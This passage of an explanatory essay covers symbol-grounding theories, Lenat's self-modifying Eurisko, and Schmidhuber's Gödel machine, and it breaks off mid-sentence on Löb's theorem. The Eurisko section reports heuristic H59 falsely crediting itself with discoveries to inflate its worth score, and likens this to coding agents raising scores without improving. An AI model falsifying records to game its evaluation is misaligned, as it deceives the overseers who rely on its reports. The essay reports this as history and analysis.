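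Bielecka also finds Taddeo and Floridi's notion of action seriously defective. They count both what machine 1 takes in and what it does as actions, so detecting darkness grounds a symbol in the same way as turning left, and neither needs a purpose. This makes it hard to say why a drop in battery voltage, which also changes the robot's state, is not an action.

Bielecka's more fundamental objection is that FOTOC's symbols cannot misrepresent anything. Suppose someone covers the robot's sensors with tape in a bright room. Machine 1 enters S_dark and machine 2 produces Sym7. An observer would call this a mistake, but Sym7 is correct because it means S_dark, and the robot is in S_dark. She concludes that such symbols are useless to the robot, and that the theory does not explain why the robot should ground them.

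Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no agent, including the two-machine agent, can meet the zero semantic commitment condition. Symbols have right and wrong uses, so meaning requires an agent for which some outcomes count as success. But Floridi had rejected rival systems because their standard of success was built in or came from a teacher. If the two-machine agent has goals, it breaks the condition as its rivals did. If it has none, it resembles a sunflower turning towards the sun, Taddeo and Floridi's own example of behaviour that needs no meaning.

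Taddeo and Floridi could reply that their condition forbids built-in meanings but does not mention goals. Müller accepts that plants have goals without having semantics, so an agent could inherit a drive to survive without inheriting any meanings. However, the same defence would also apply to rivals with built-in standards of success. It is also less convincing for a simulation than for nature, because a person has to decide which pairings are rewarded with energy, which makes that person look rather like a teacher working through the environment.

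Müller would prefer to drop the condition. He distinguishes an easy problem, how to reproduce the abilities and functions of meaning in artificial agents, from a hard one, how physical processes give rise to meaning. The hard problem involves the conscious experience of understanding, and he considers only the easy one urgent.

Floridi's later work suggests a stricter view, though it does not answer these critics directly. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get around the grounding problem by relying on text that people have already grounded. They think current robots also fall short, because these robots process digital representations of sensor data and do not experience the world. Floridi and colleagues also require a speaker who can give reasons for a claim and take responsibility for it, which is close to Müller's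 point about right and wrong use. FOTOC would apparently fail both requirements. They leave open whether much richer contact with the world could someday be enough.

### An agent that varies its own structure

An agent's symbols can be wrong only if the agent has a standard of success that does not come from a designer. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, van Hateren (2015) identifies reproduction as such a standard.

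He defines fitness as the number of offspring an organism can expect per unit of time. This rate changes constantly, dropping when food is scarce and reaching zero at death. The organism cannot observe its true fitness, f_true, but it can contain a process that estimates f_true from the available cues. The estimate, f_est, need not exist as a single quantity anywhere in the body.

The estimate controls how much the organism changes itself. The changes are random, and their variance is roughly proportional to 1/f_est. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an estimate of 4 gives a variance of 0.25 and a typical step of 0.5, while an estimate of 0.25 gives a variance of 4 and a typical step of 2. So an organism changes little when it is doing well and much more when it is in trouble. The changes may affect its offspring, or its own behaviour through learning.

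Random changes often do harm, but an organism with low fitness that doesn't change will probably die out anyway. If a large change happens to produce high fitness, the estimate rises, variation falls and the organism stays close to the improved version. Its descendants can then multiply exponentially, which on average makes up for the failures. Van Hateren reports that this worked in evolutionary simulations, for both inherited and learned changes. The mechanism is only for changes with unpredictable effects. An organism that already knows what will help, through inheritance or learning, can simply do it.

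In this theory, all meaning starts from the fact that f_est, an organism's estimate of its fitness, is about f_true, its actual fitness. The two arise from separate processes, and an organism could form its estimate in many ways, but lineages whose estimates were badly wrong have mostly died out. The parts of the estimate get their meaning from this relation. For example, an internal symbol for danger may combine several cues that lower the estimate, and it refers to whatever lowers the organism's actual fitness. When animals benefit from warning each other, communication aligns their symbols for danger.

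This allows for the kind of error that Bielecka found missing in the two-machine agent. The symbol for danger may include irrelevant cues or leave out a real threat. An animal that mistakes a harmless shadow for a predator lowers its estimate of its fitness, although its fitness has not fallen. This is an error whether or not anyone observes it, because evolution has shaped the estimate to track fitness.

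It is less clear that random variation is necessary for meaning. Van Hateren holds that a direct causal link, such as a wire from a sensor to a motor, does not represent anything, and that controlling the amount of random change makes the link indirect enough to do so. But the possibility of error seems to come from selection. A frog's reflex to snap at small moving objects also exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it goes wrong when the object is a pellet. If selection is enough for meaning in this sense, many simple reflexes have it without any estimate of fitness. Otherwise, the theory needs a further reason why controlling variation creates reference and controlling a muscle does not.

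### Why artificial agents should not copy it

An artificial version would have to reproduce without human help, including finding its own materials and energy. Its initial structure would need to be able to evolve indefinitely, and its designers would have to build in a first estimate of fitness that could evolve with the rest.

Van Hateren thinks these problems are hard, but he worries more about the consequences of solving them. Exponential growth is essential to the mechanism because it preserves the rare successes. Artificial agents with this ability would occasionally multiply into a plague and compete with living things, including people, for resources. Their ultimate goal would be fast reproduction, which is unrelated to human purposes. He therefore sees compelling reasons not to build them. A population confined to a simulated world would presumably be safer, but its symbols would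 be about that world rather than the real one.

Replacing fitness with a goal that people choose leaves open how the successful variants multiply. Suppose a robot estimates how fast it can cross a floor and makes larger changes to itself when it is slow. If people select and copy the fast variants, the robots' symbols depend on human goals again. If the robots reproduce by themselves, their actual fitness may have little to do with speed, so the estimate is no longer about what determines their survival.

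The chosen goal may not last either. The robot's measure of success is part of its structure, so it changes with the rest of that structure. Variants whose measure favours reproduction will leave more descendants, so the goal will gradually turn into reproduction. Van Hateren expects this to happen faster in more intelligent agents, because intelligence requires frequent changes of subgoal. Designers might be able to isolate the goal from change, but this could prevent agents from aligning their symbols with each other. He leaves open whether some other mechanism could provide aboutness without these problems.

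### A claimed proof that symbols cannot ground themselves

Both designs assume that symbols need a link to something other than more symbols. Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that a purely symbolic system cannot provide its own foundation for meaning. The argument uses these definitions:

- D(s) is the set of symbols that directly define the symbol s.
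- G is a set of symbols that count as grounded by stipulation. They have no definitions.
- C(s) is the set that contains s and every symbol reached from it by following definitions.
- A symbol s is groundable if C(s) contains at least one member of G.
- A system is purely symbolic if G is empty.

Suppose that D(zebra) = {horse, stripes} and that "horse" is in G. Then "zebra" is groundable, even if "stripes" means nothing to the system. This requirement is so weak that, in a dictionary where chains of definitions connect almost all the entries, a single known character could make nearly all the others groundable, though Harnad's learner would still not understand them.

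If G is empty, no symbol can reach it, so nothing is groundable. This follows directly from the definitions and is not evidence against Sloman, who would say that a running program's symbols reach its memory cells. Leaving G empty assumes that such links do not count.

Liu's first theorem is the stronger claim that no purely symbolic system that can express arithmetic can determine, completely and consistently, which of its own sentences are groundable. The proof constructs a sentence P equivalent to "P is not groundable", much as a quine contains its own text. If P is ungroundable, the system proves P. Liu treats this as a paradox, arguing that a consistent system should not prove sentences that are meaningless by its own definitions.

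But there is no contradiction, because P is ungroundable and that is what it states. To get a contradiction, Liu would need a rule that consistent systems prove only groundable sentences, and the axioms contain no such rule. The system can answer completely and consistently by saying "not groundable" every time. Liu's appendix also argues that groundability is computable, and if so, a system with enough arithmetic can settle every case. The theorem is therefore false as stated. The comparison with "this sentence is not true" fails because a groundable sentence, unlike a true one, can state something false.

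The same confusion affects the next theorem, in which Liu argues that any system with a finite, fixed set of grounded symbols can prove some sentence that those symbols cannot ground. The proof rejects the possibility that the sentence is groundable, because the system would then prove its negation. But proving the negation would create no contradiction, since the sentence would just be false. For example, suppose the numeral 0 is in G and a sentence reaches every symbol it contains. The self-referential sentence is then groundable, because it contains a numeral built from 0, and the system can consistently refute it.

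Liu also argues that no general internal rule could link every ungrounded sentence to a grounded symbol. Applied to P, the rule would make P groundable and so falsify something the system had already proved. But P described the system before the rule changed it. Similarly, "Nobody has ever edited this program" is true until someone edits the program. A system that modifies itself has to revise such sentences, and a causal connection between the system and its self-description keeps them current.

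None of this shows that agents with sensors cannot ground their symbols. The first theorem excludes such agents by definition, and Liu accepts that new experience can add members to G. The last theorem is meant to cover agents that use a fixed algorithm to decide what to add. Liu reasons that the agent and the algorithm together form a larger fixed system, whose initial axioms and rules determine everything it will do. This is true only if the system receives no outside input. Two copies of a robot with the same learning rule could acquire different symbols if one were placed in a forest and the other in a city. The definitions also cannot settle whether FOTOC's Sym7 belongs in G, which is the point on which Taddeo and Floridi disagree with their critics.

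### What reading and rewriting contribute

| | Two-machine agent | Fitness-estimating agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reads | Machine 1's internal states | Cues about its surroundings and itself |
| What it rewrites | Stored pairs of states and symbols | Its own structure, including the estimate |
| What stays fixed | The resolution of both machines during an agent's life | The dependence on reproduction |
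| What checks the changes | Energy in the local niche | Survival and reproduction |

Neither agent reads its source code. The two-machine agent still depends on reading, because without it machine 2 would have no object for Sym7 to name. But reading alone does not make it possible for Sym7 to be wrong about the room, as the taped sensors show.

Errors in the fitness-estimating agent's estimates matter because they affect how it rewrites itself. If the estimate is too high, the agent stays the same when it should change. If it is too low, the agent may discard a structure that works. The random changes contain no knowledge of the world, but reproduction preserves the ones that fit, so this agent's symbols depend on both rewriting and an outside check.

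A companion paper, *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Liu, 2025), makes the need for outside information more precise. It represents a world as a string of bits and counts it as grounded in a program if, given the program, a much shorter description can reproduce the string. This is a poor definition of meaning, since every program then grounds a string of a million zeros. But Liu also argues, soundly in outline, that a program cannot work out from its existing code how to compress an unfamiliar world. A deterministic program without input cannot produce much more information than its own text contains, so reading or rewriting its code without new observations adds no information about the world that the code did not already contain.

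Liu describes an agent that keeps its sensory observations by updating its own code, but a program whose code never changes could store the same observations as data.

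## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. The program stored part of what it learned as changes to its own heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Some of these heuristics wrote and edited others, whereas in 3-Lisp a programmer had to write every reflective procedure in advance.

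### AM and its fixed heuristics

AM, Eurisko's predecessor and Lenat's doctoral project, explored elementary mathematics without a set goal. As Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), it began with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as union, and about 250 heuristics. An agenda listed small tasks in order of priority, with reasons for each. AM took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it, and these created new concepts and added new tasks.

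Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM reached the prime numbers. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM later produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

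After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic. When he added some new ones, the share rose slightly. AM could not change its own heuristics, so he designed a successor, Eurisko, that could.

### Units, slots and worth

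*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program made of units, which are named records with slots for their properties. The unit `EnergyGun`, for a weapon in a war game, has a slot `Worth` for how useful the weapon is on a ship, on a scale up to 1000. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made ships immune to energy guns. A separate slot, `MyWorth`, records how useful the unit itself has been to the program. It fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and gained little from it. The two slots separate a symbol from its object, as Smith had insisted.

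Heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions and actions, so a heuristic that edited weapons could also edit heuristics. Eurisko worked in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games, then a task from that topic's agenda, and then the heuristics to run on the task. Lenat also stored these loops as units so that Eurisko could improve its own control code, but its changes to that code always caused bugs.

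### One edit, step by step

Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test for whether it really was. Lenat describes what happened when Eurisko edited the quick test of a heuristic called H12.

1. H12 had a long record of use. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, and heuristics count as operators, so a task to generalise H12 went on an agenda.
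2. When the task came up, one of the applicable heuristics found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR instead.
3. H12′ passed its quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the quick test was no faster.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another prohibited generalising the quick test at all.
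5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

The quick test exists to save time, and the edit defeated that purpose. Suppose a test has two independent conditions, each true in a tenth of cases. With AND, one case in 100 goes on to the slower test, but with OR, 19 in 100 do. Eurisko discovered the problem only by making the change and measuring the result, and it then stored a rule against repeating it. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which fits this case.

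### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, which made far too many combinations to try. Lenat, who had never played the game, described it to Eurisko in 146 units. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships with huge guns, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated to be best.

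Eurisko changed its fleet designs, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the old and new fleets. After each battle it compared the two sides and wrote several rules, each of which would favour the winning design. It checked these against records of earlier battles, and if more than one survived, it designed new fleets to distinguish between the rules. The surviving rules then limited which changes it tried. The most general rule was to choose a nearly extreme value for each parameter.

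The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle against twenty large ships, the first exchange of fire left the fleet with 81 ships and the enemy with 15, and the fifth destroyed the last enemy ship. Most opponents resigned early, and the fleet won the tournament.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat readily admitted that such findings had little to do with real naval warfare.

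The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of the old designs were now useless or illegal, but most of the general heuristics still worked. The nearly-extreme rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which played a key role in another winning fleet. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he won again, so he withdrew.

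The second win is some evidence that Eurisko's learning carried over to a changed task. It is weaker evidence about self-editing, because Lenat inspected the results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone. Nobody ran a copy with its heuristics frozen on the new rules. The closest comparison is from a simulation of biological evolution, in which Lenat found almost no progress with random mutations and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. This supports the claim that learned rules help, but it does not show how much is gained by letting rules edit other rules.

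### Designing chips

Lenat also used Eurisko to design three-dimensional microchips. The program generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, tried to match that relationship to a known function and evaluated the result. Early runs quickly produced familiar parts such as the silicon diode, because these were short expressions in the notation Lenat had supplied. James Gibbons, the project's chip expert, thought this notation described devices at too low a level, so the team switched to describing the paths current takes.

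Heuristics about symmetry then led to a small device that computes NAND and OR at the same time. About one in 500 plausible candidate devices was interesting. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports three experiments that yielded some novel designs and design rules. One less practical discovery was a memory cell that, Lenat wrote, would be most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip.

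### A heuristic that gave itself credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team examined it with some excitement but could not see why it did so well. They eventually found that whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59's worth kept rising although it had discovered nothing. Modern coding agents can also raise their scores without improving.

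H59 could falsify the records Eurisko used to calculate worth, so it did not need to change the calculation itself. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally placed a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

Another heuristic stated that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete this one among the first, which solved the problem, but Lenat could not rely on a bad rule to remove itself.

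H59 also poses a problem for a simple view of grounding. A slot that names a unit in the same memory is linked to its object about as directly as a symbol can be. That link determined which unit the entry crediting H59 was about, but it did not make the entry true. The entry was false, and the false credit made H59 more successful inside the program.

### Why small edits to AM's code made sense

AM had worked much better than Lenat's early attempts at Eurisko, and he came to think that Lisp was the reason. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. In simplified form, the definition of a set of sets was:

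```lisp
(lambda (s)
  (and (is-set s) (every s is-set)))
```

This checks that `s` is a set and that every member of `s` is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace `is-set` with `is-list` in both places. The result defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM treated the new code as the definition of a related concept and searched for examples of it.

The replacement ignored meaning, but the result was usually meaningful because Lisp is close to mathematics. Common mathematical ideas are short Lisp programs, and small changes to them often give other mathematical ideas. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown conclude that the form in which a program stores its knowledge plays a crucial role in discovery, and ask where the meaning of AM's concepts really resides. They accept that any program that generated enough short pieces of Lisp would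 produce some that an observer could read as mathematics. They consider this interesting in itself, and a reason to look for notations that would do the same for other subjects.

Some of the meaning must then come from the people who designed Lisp. But AM's code for primes separates primes from other numbers whether or not anyone reads it. This link is closer than the one between `salary` and somebody's wages, because a computer can do arithmetic itself, while wages exist outside it. In Traveller, Eurisko could correct its estimate of energy guns after losing battles, but only for guns in the simulation. Lenat recognised this limit, writing that a program that experimented with a simulator of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's.

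### When the notation did not fit

Lenat had expected to discover heuristics the same way AM discovered mathematics, but the results were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions. Some of these slots held more than a page of Lisp, and an arbitrary change to that much code nearly always breaks it.

He solved this by dividing the two slots into dozens of specialised ones. For instance, many heuristics ended by printing something, so he gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

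Eurisko's edits to ordinary Lisp code could introduce bugs. Lisp has a fast test, `EQ`, for whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a slower one, `EQUAL`, for whether they have the same structure. Eurisko correctly conjectured that `EQ` was a special case of `EQUAL`, and replaced `EQUAL` with `EQ` in parts of its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because two separate copies of a list are `EQUAL` but not `EQ`.

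Removing conditions joined by `AND` caused errors too. Lisp checks such conditions in order, so the first can prevent an error in the second, as when a program checks that x is a number before comparing it with 5. Eurisko used these errors to derive a heuristic that distinguished conditions whose order matters from those that can run in any order. It already had access to the text of its code, but it learned the difference only by running the altered code.

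### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984; reprinted in Partridge 1990) criticised AI research that relied on large, impressive programs without stating clearly how they worked, and used AM as their example. They warned that an author's written theory may not match the program meant to support it. Lenat had claimed that AM's whole control structure was to take the top task from the agenda and carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found that some rules needed information about earlier steps that this scheme didn't provide. Others used undefined phrases such as "structurally similar", which could hide much of what the program did. AM also gave priority to anything the user had recently mentioned, so a person could steer it towards a discovery.

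Lenat agreed with their general point, though he wished they had chosen another program. He admitted some sloppiness in his thesis, which described 243 rules. The code had about 150, some of them very large, because it often combined several of the thesis's rules into one. He said the control structure was as simple as he had described, but some of the rules were complicated. He thus answered the charge that he misdescribed the main loop, but conceded that a reader could not have rebuilt AM from the thesis. Combining rules also makes self-editing harder, because a program cannot easily revise one rule if its code is mixed up with that of two others.

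The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because no follow-up studies established what had caused its successes and failures. Such studies were difficult while Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in an archive of Stanford files that had been password-protected while he was alive.

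In *EURISKO*, a user called seveno4 has since published a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived form of the Lisp system Lenat used. According to White_Flame, it needed almost no changes. The instructions explain how to start the program but list no discoveries or Traveller fleet, so the rerun does not confirm Lenat's results. The recovered files may also differ from the version that won the tournaments. Lenat ran that version on Xerox machines, and his memory image from them has probably been lost.

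### Why the improvement levelled off

In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but Lenat reported that none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. In Traveller, the program ran out of things to try. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

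Part of the difficulty was the effort that testing required. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. If testing a heuristic for writing heuristics requires a dozen heuristics, it requires 144 concepts. Improvements at higher levels would therefore have to be much more valuable to justify the effort, and Eurisko's rarely were.

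In their 2008 debate about self-improving AI, Yudkowsky and Hanson drew different lessons from Eurisko. Yudkowsky was struck that it could modify even the rules that modified its rules, which made it more recursive than human thought or natural selection. It still stopped making progress, because each improvement led to too few others. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people search a large space of possibilities efficiently.

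Hanson favoured Lenat's own conclusion that architecture is overrated and AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat had acted on this conclusion by starting Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand.

The new heuristics Lenat gave AM helped only slightly, but adding a handful of rules is a very small test of Hanson's view. The largest reported gain came when Lenat divided long heuristics into short slots, which changed how Eurisko stored its knowledge more than how much it had. People did much of that redesign, and although Eurisko could define new slots, this was not enough to keep it improving without human help.

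## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Eurisko ranked its heuristics by their records, so H59 could reach the top by altering those records. Lenat responded by putting some code out of the program's reach. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, later proposed instead that a program could rewrite any of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) names the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to their own provability.

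### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that checked their self-modifications by experience. A learner's policy, meaning everything about it that could change, included the instructions for changing the policy, so the learner could alter how it learned. At times set by its policy, the learner ran the success-story algorithm, which undid earlier self-modifications unless reward had come in faster since they were made.

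Suppose a learner earns 10 points in its first 100 steps and then modifies itself. It earns 30 points in the next 100 steps, modifies itself again, and earns 20 in the 100 after that. At step 300 it has earned 0.2 points per step since the second change, but 0.25 since the first. Reward has not come faster since the second change, so the algorithm undoes it. The first change stays, because 0.25 is better than the lifetime average of 0.2. Each change gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward from later changes that it made possible.

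Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task purely by modifying themselves, in a partly observable environment with far more possible states than most in the literature. But the algorithm can evaluate a change only after it has been running for some time. A harmful change reduces reward until the algorithm removes it, and a run of bad luck can make a good change look harmful. The Gödel machine would instead have to prove that a change is beneficial before making it.

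### What the machine contains

A Gödel machine runs in discrete cycles, from cycle 1 until its last, cycle T. Its memory at any moment is a string of bits, s. The initial program, p, has two parts that share the processor. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites.

A utility function defines what counts as useful. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

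u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at cycle t, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by their probabilities. The utility of a state is the total reward that the machine can expect from then on. The proof search uses cycles that the machine could otherwise use to earn reward, so the formula takes the search time into account.

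The proof searcher starts from axioms, which it treats as true without proof. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the memory, for example that the instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program itself;
- the designers' assumptions about the environment, such as a set of possible environments with their probabilities;
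- the inputs that count as reward, the costs of computing and acting, and the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory.

The program therefore contains a description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible for the same reason a program can print its own text.

The machine can also turn observations into theorems. An instruction called `state2theorem` reads part of the memory and adds a line to the proof, such as "at cycle 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". Reading the memory is often quicker than deriving its contents from the initial state. Inputs are stored in memory too, so the proofs can include facts about the environment. The instruction does nothing if reading the bits would change them, as it would with the instruction counter.

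By Sloman's standard, the machine's symbols for its own memory refer to something, since the hardware can use an address to reach the bits stored there. The machine can also compare its theorems about those bits with the bits themselves. Its symbols for the environment depend much more on the designers, who decide that a certain pattern of input bits is a reward, or means a robot has hit a wall, and write this into the axioms.

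The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are short programs that generate proofs. They can alter a proof only through six fixed instructions, none of which can add a line that does not follow from the axioms or from observation. A technique also writes a candidate program, `switchprog`, that would carry out the rewrite. The aim is to prove a target theorem of this form, where `switchbit` is a single bit that starts at 0:

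u(state at time t₁ with `switchbit` = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with `switchbit` = 0)

If the bit is 1, `switchprog` takes over; otherwise the present program continues and keeps searching for other rewrites. So the machine has to prove that switching at t₁ has a higher expected reward than continuing. Once in control, `switchprog` can change everything except what only the hardware can change, such as the clock.

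### Interrupting a long calculation to press a lever

Schmidhuber sketches a simple case in which the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Its initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a general-purpose agent designed by Marcus Hutter that examines every proof up to a certain length before its first action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine runs for a million cycles, a press takes ten cycles and earns one point, nothing else earns points, and Hutter's agent needs the first 900,000 cycles to prepare.

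1. During the preparation, the proof searcher tries a technique that writes a short program into `switchprog`. All this program does is press the lever over and over.
2. From the axioms about the hardware and the reward, the technique proves that if the short program takes over at cycle 50,000, it will make 95,000 presses in the remaining 950,000 cycles.
3. The technique must then prove that the unchanged program would earn less. That program would earn only 10,000 points if it finished its preparation first, but it might find another rewrite before then. However, no program can press more than once every ten cycles, so one that starts even a single cycle late can make at most 94,999 presses.
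4. The last line of the proof is now a target theorem, with t₁ just before cycle 50,000. An instruction called `check` recognises it and makes sure that t₁ has not passed. It then sets `switchbit` to 1, waits until t₁ is over and hands control to the short program.
5. The short program presses the lever until the machine's life ends. It can delete the proof searcher, which has no further use.

Schmidhuber accepts this outcome, writing that in some uninteresting environments a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb. Such a machine improves once and then stops, like the compiler that compiles itself, but here stopping is the right decision.

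Other rewrites would change less of the machine. One might alter how the two parts of the program share the processor, or the order in which the program tries proofs. A machine with an expected lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. The machine might even replace its utility function, but only if the new function is better as measured by the old one.

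### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A program that accepts any improvement it finds can get stuck with a small one and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out in a particular sense. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, every rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative.

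This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the value of carrying on already includes whatever the machine would find later. Suppose rewrite A is worth 100 points, and the unchanged machine would find rewrite B tomorrow, worth 150 points minus 10 for the delay. Carrying on is then worth 140, so the target theorem for A is false. But if the machine would never find B, it may well switch to A. "Globally optimal" therefore means better than anything this machine would otherwise have done, and the machine may be unable to reach the best possible program.

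The comparison also covers all later rewrites. A new proof searcher that approved bad changes would lower the expected reward, which would count against installing it. So the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise its rewrites, or a third to supervise the second.

Consistent axioms are not quite enough for the theorem, because they can still be false. If an axiom wrongly states that pressing a lever gives a reward, the machine may prove that it should press the lever for the rest of its lifetime. If later observations contradict the axiom, the machine can prove any target theorem, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble. For example, a press that earns nothing does not contradict an axiom that the lever gives a reward with probability 0.99. The probabilities must still be roughly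 right, or the machine will calculate the wrong expected reward.

According to Serious Science's lecture *Gödel Machine*, these machines in a certain sense formalise Good's informal remarks about an intelligence explosion. They make one of his ideas precise, since a rewrite can improve the part of the program that finds rewrites. But the theorem sets no minimum pace of improvement, so a Gödel machine that runs for a century without proving a single target theorem also satisfies it.

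### Improvements without a proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore be impossible to prove useful, and a Gödel machine ignores these even with unlimited time. A real machine must also ignore rewrites whose proofs are too long for it to find.

Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because humans cannot prove such things either. But engineers seldom insist on proof. Lenat tried out Eurisko's fleets in simulated battles, and today's coding agents keep or discard changes to themselves based on tests. A Gödel machine could use similar evidence only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about expected reward from test results. Schmidhuber has a stronger answer to another objection, based on Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial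 behaviour. The theorem covers all programs and unlimited inputs, whereas the machine has to judge particular programs over a limited life, and programmers often prove facts about particular programs.

### The cost of the search

The initial proof searcher has to divide its time among an unlimited number of proof techniques. It gives each technique w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs, and works in phases. In phase i, it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps.

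Suppose a technique has a probability of 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, and needs 1,024 steps to produce a useful proof. It first gets that many steps in phase 20, since 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1,024. By the end of that phase, the searcher may have used about two million steps. In general, the search takes roughly 1/P(w) times as long as the best technique, and this factor is the same however hard the problem is. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard the search is optimal. But if the shortest good technique is 100 bits long and its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the factor is about 10³⁰.

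A machine with access to its own code has an advantage over Hutter's AIXI(t,l), whose proof searcher is fixed. AIXI(t,l) can never reduce its constant factors, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in typical cases. A Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one. But it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the replacement, so its lifetime may end before it makes the first improvement.

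Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on the engineering in a 2011 paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, but the lever-pressing program and the other rewrites described above remain thought experiments. Schmidhuber had ended his own paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add to the axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch. Automated theorem provers have become much stronger since then, which helps with the proof search, but they do not provide true axioms about the environment. Nobody knows how to write those down for a robot in an ordinary kitchen.

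### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. People reasoning about the machine from outside can assume this, but the machine runs into difficulties when it needs the same assumption to evaluate a successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal theory T, and that its successor will also use T. The successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. The agent usually can't check those actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, stress that future versions may be far more intelligent than the agent that has to judge them. So the agent needs a general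 argument:

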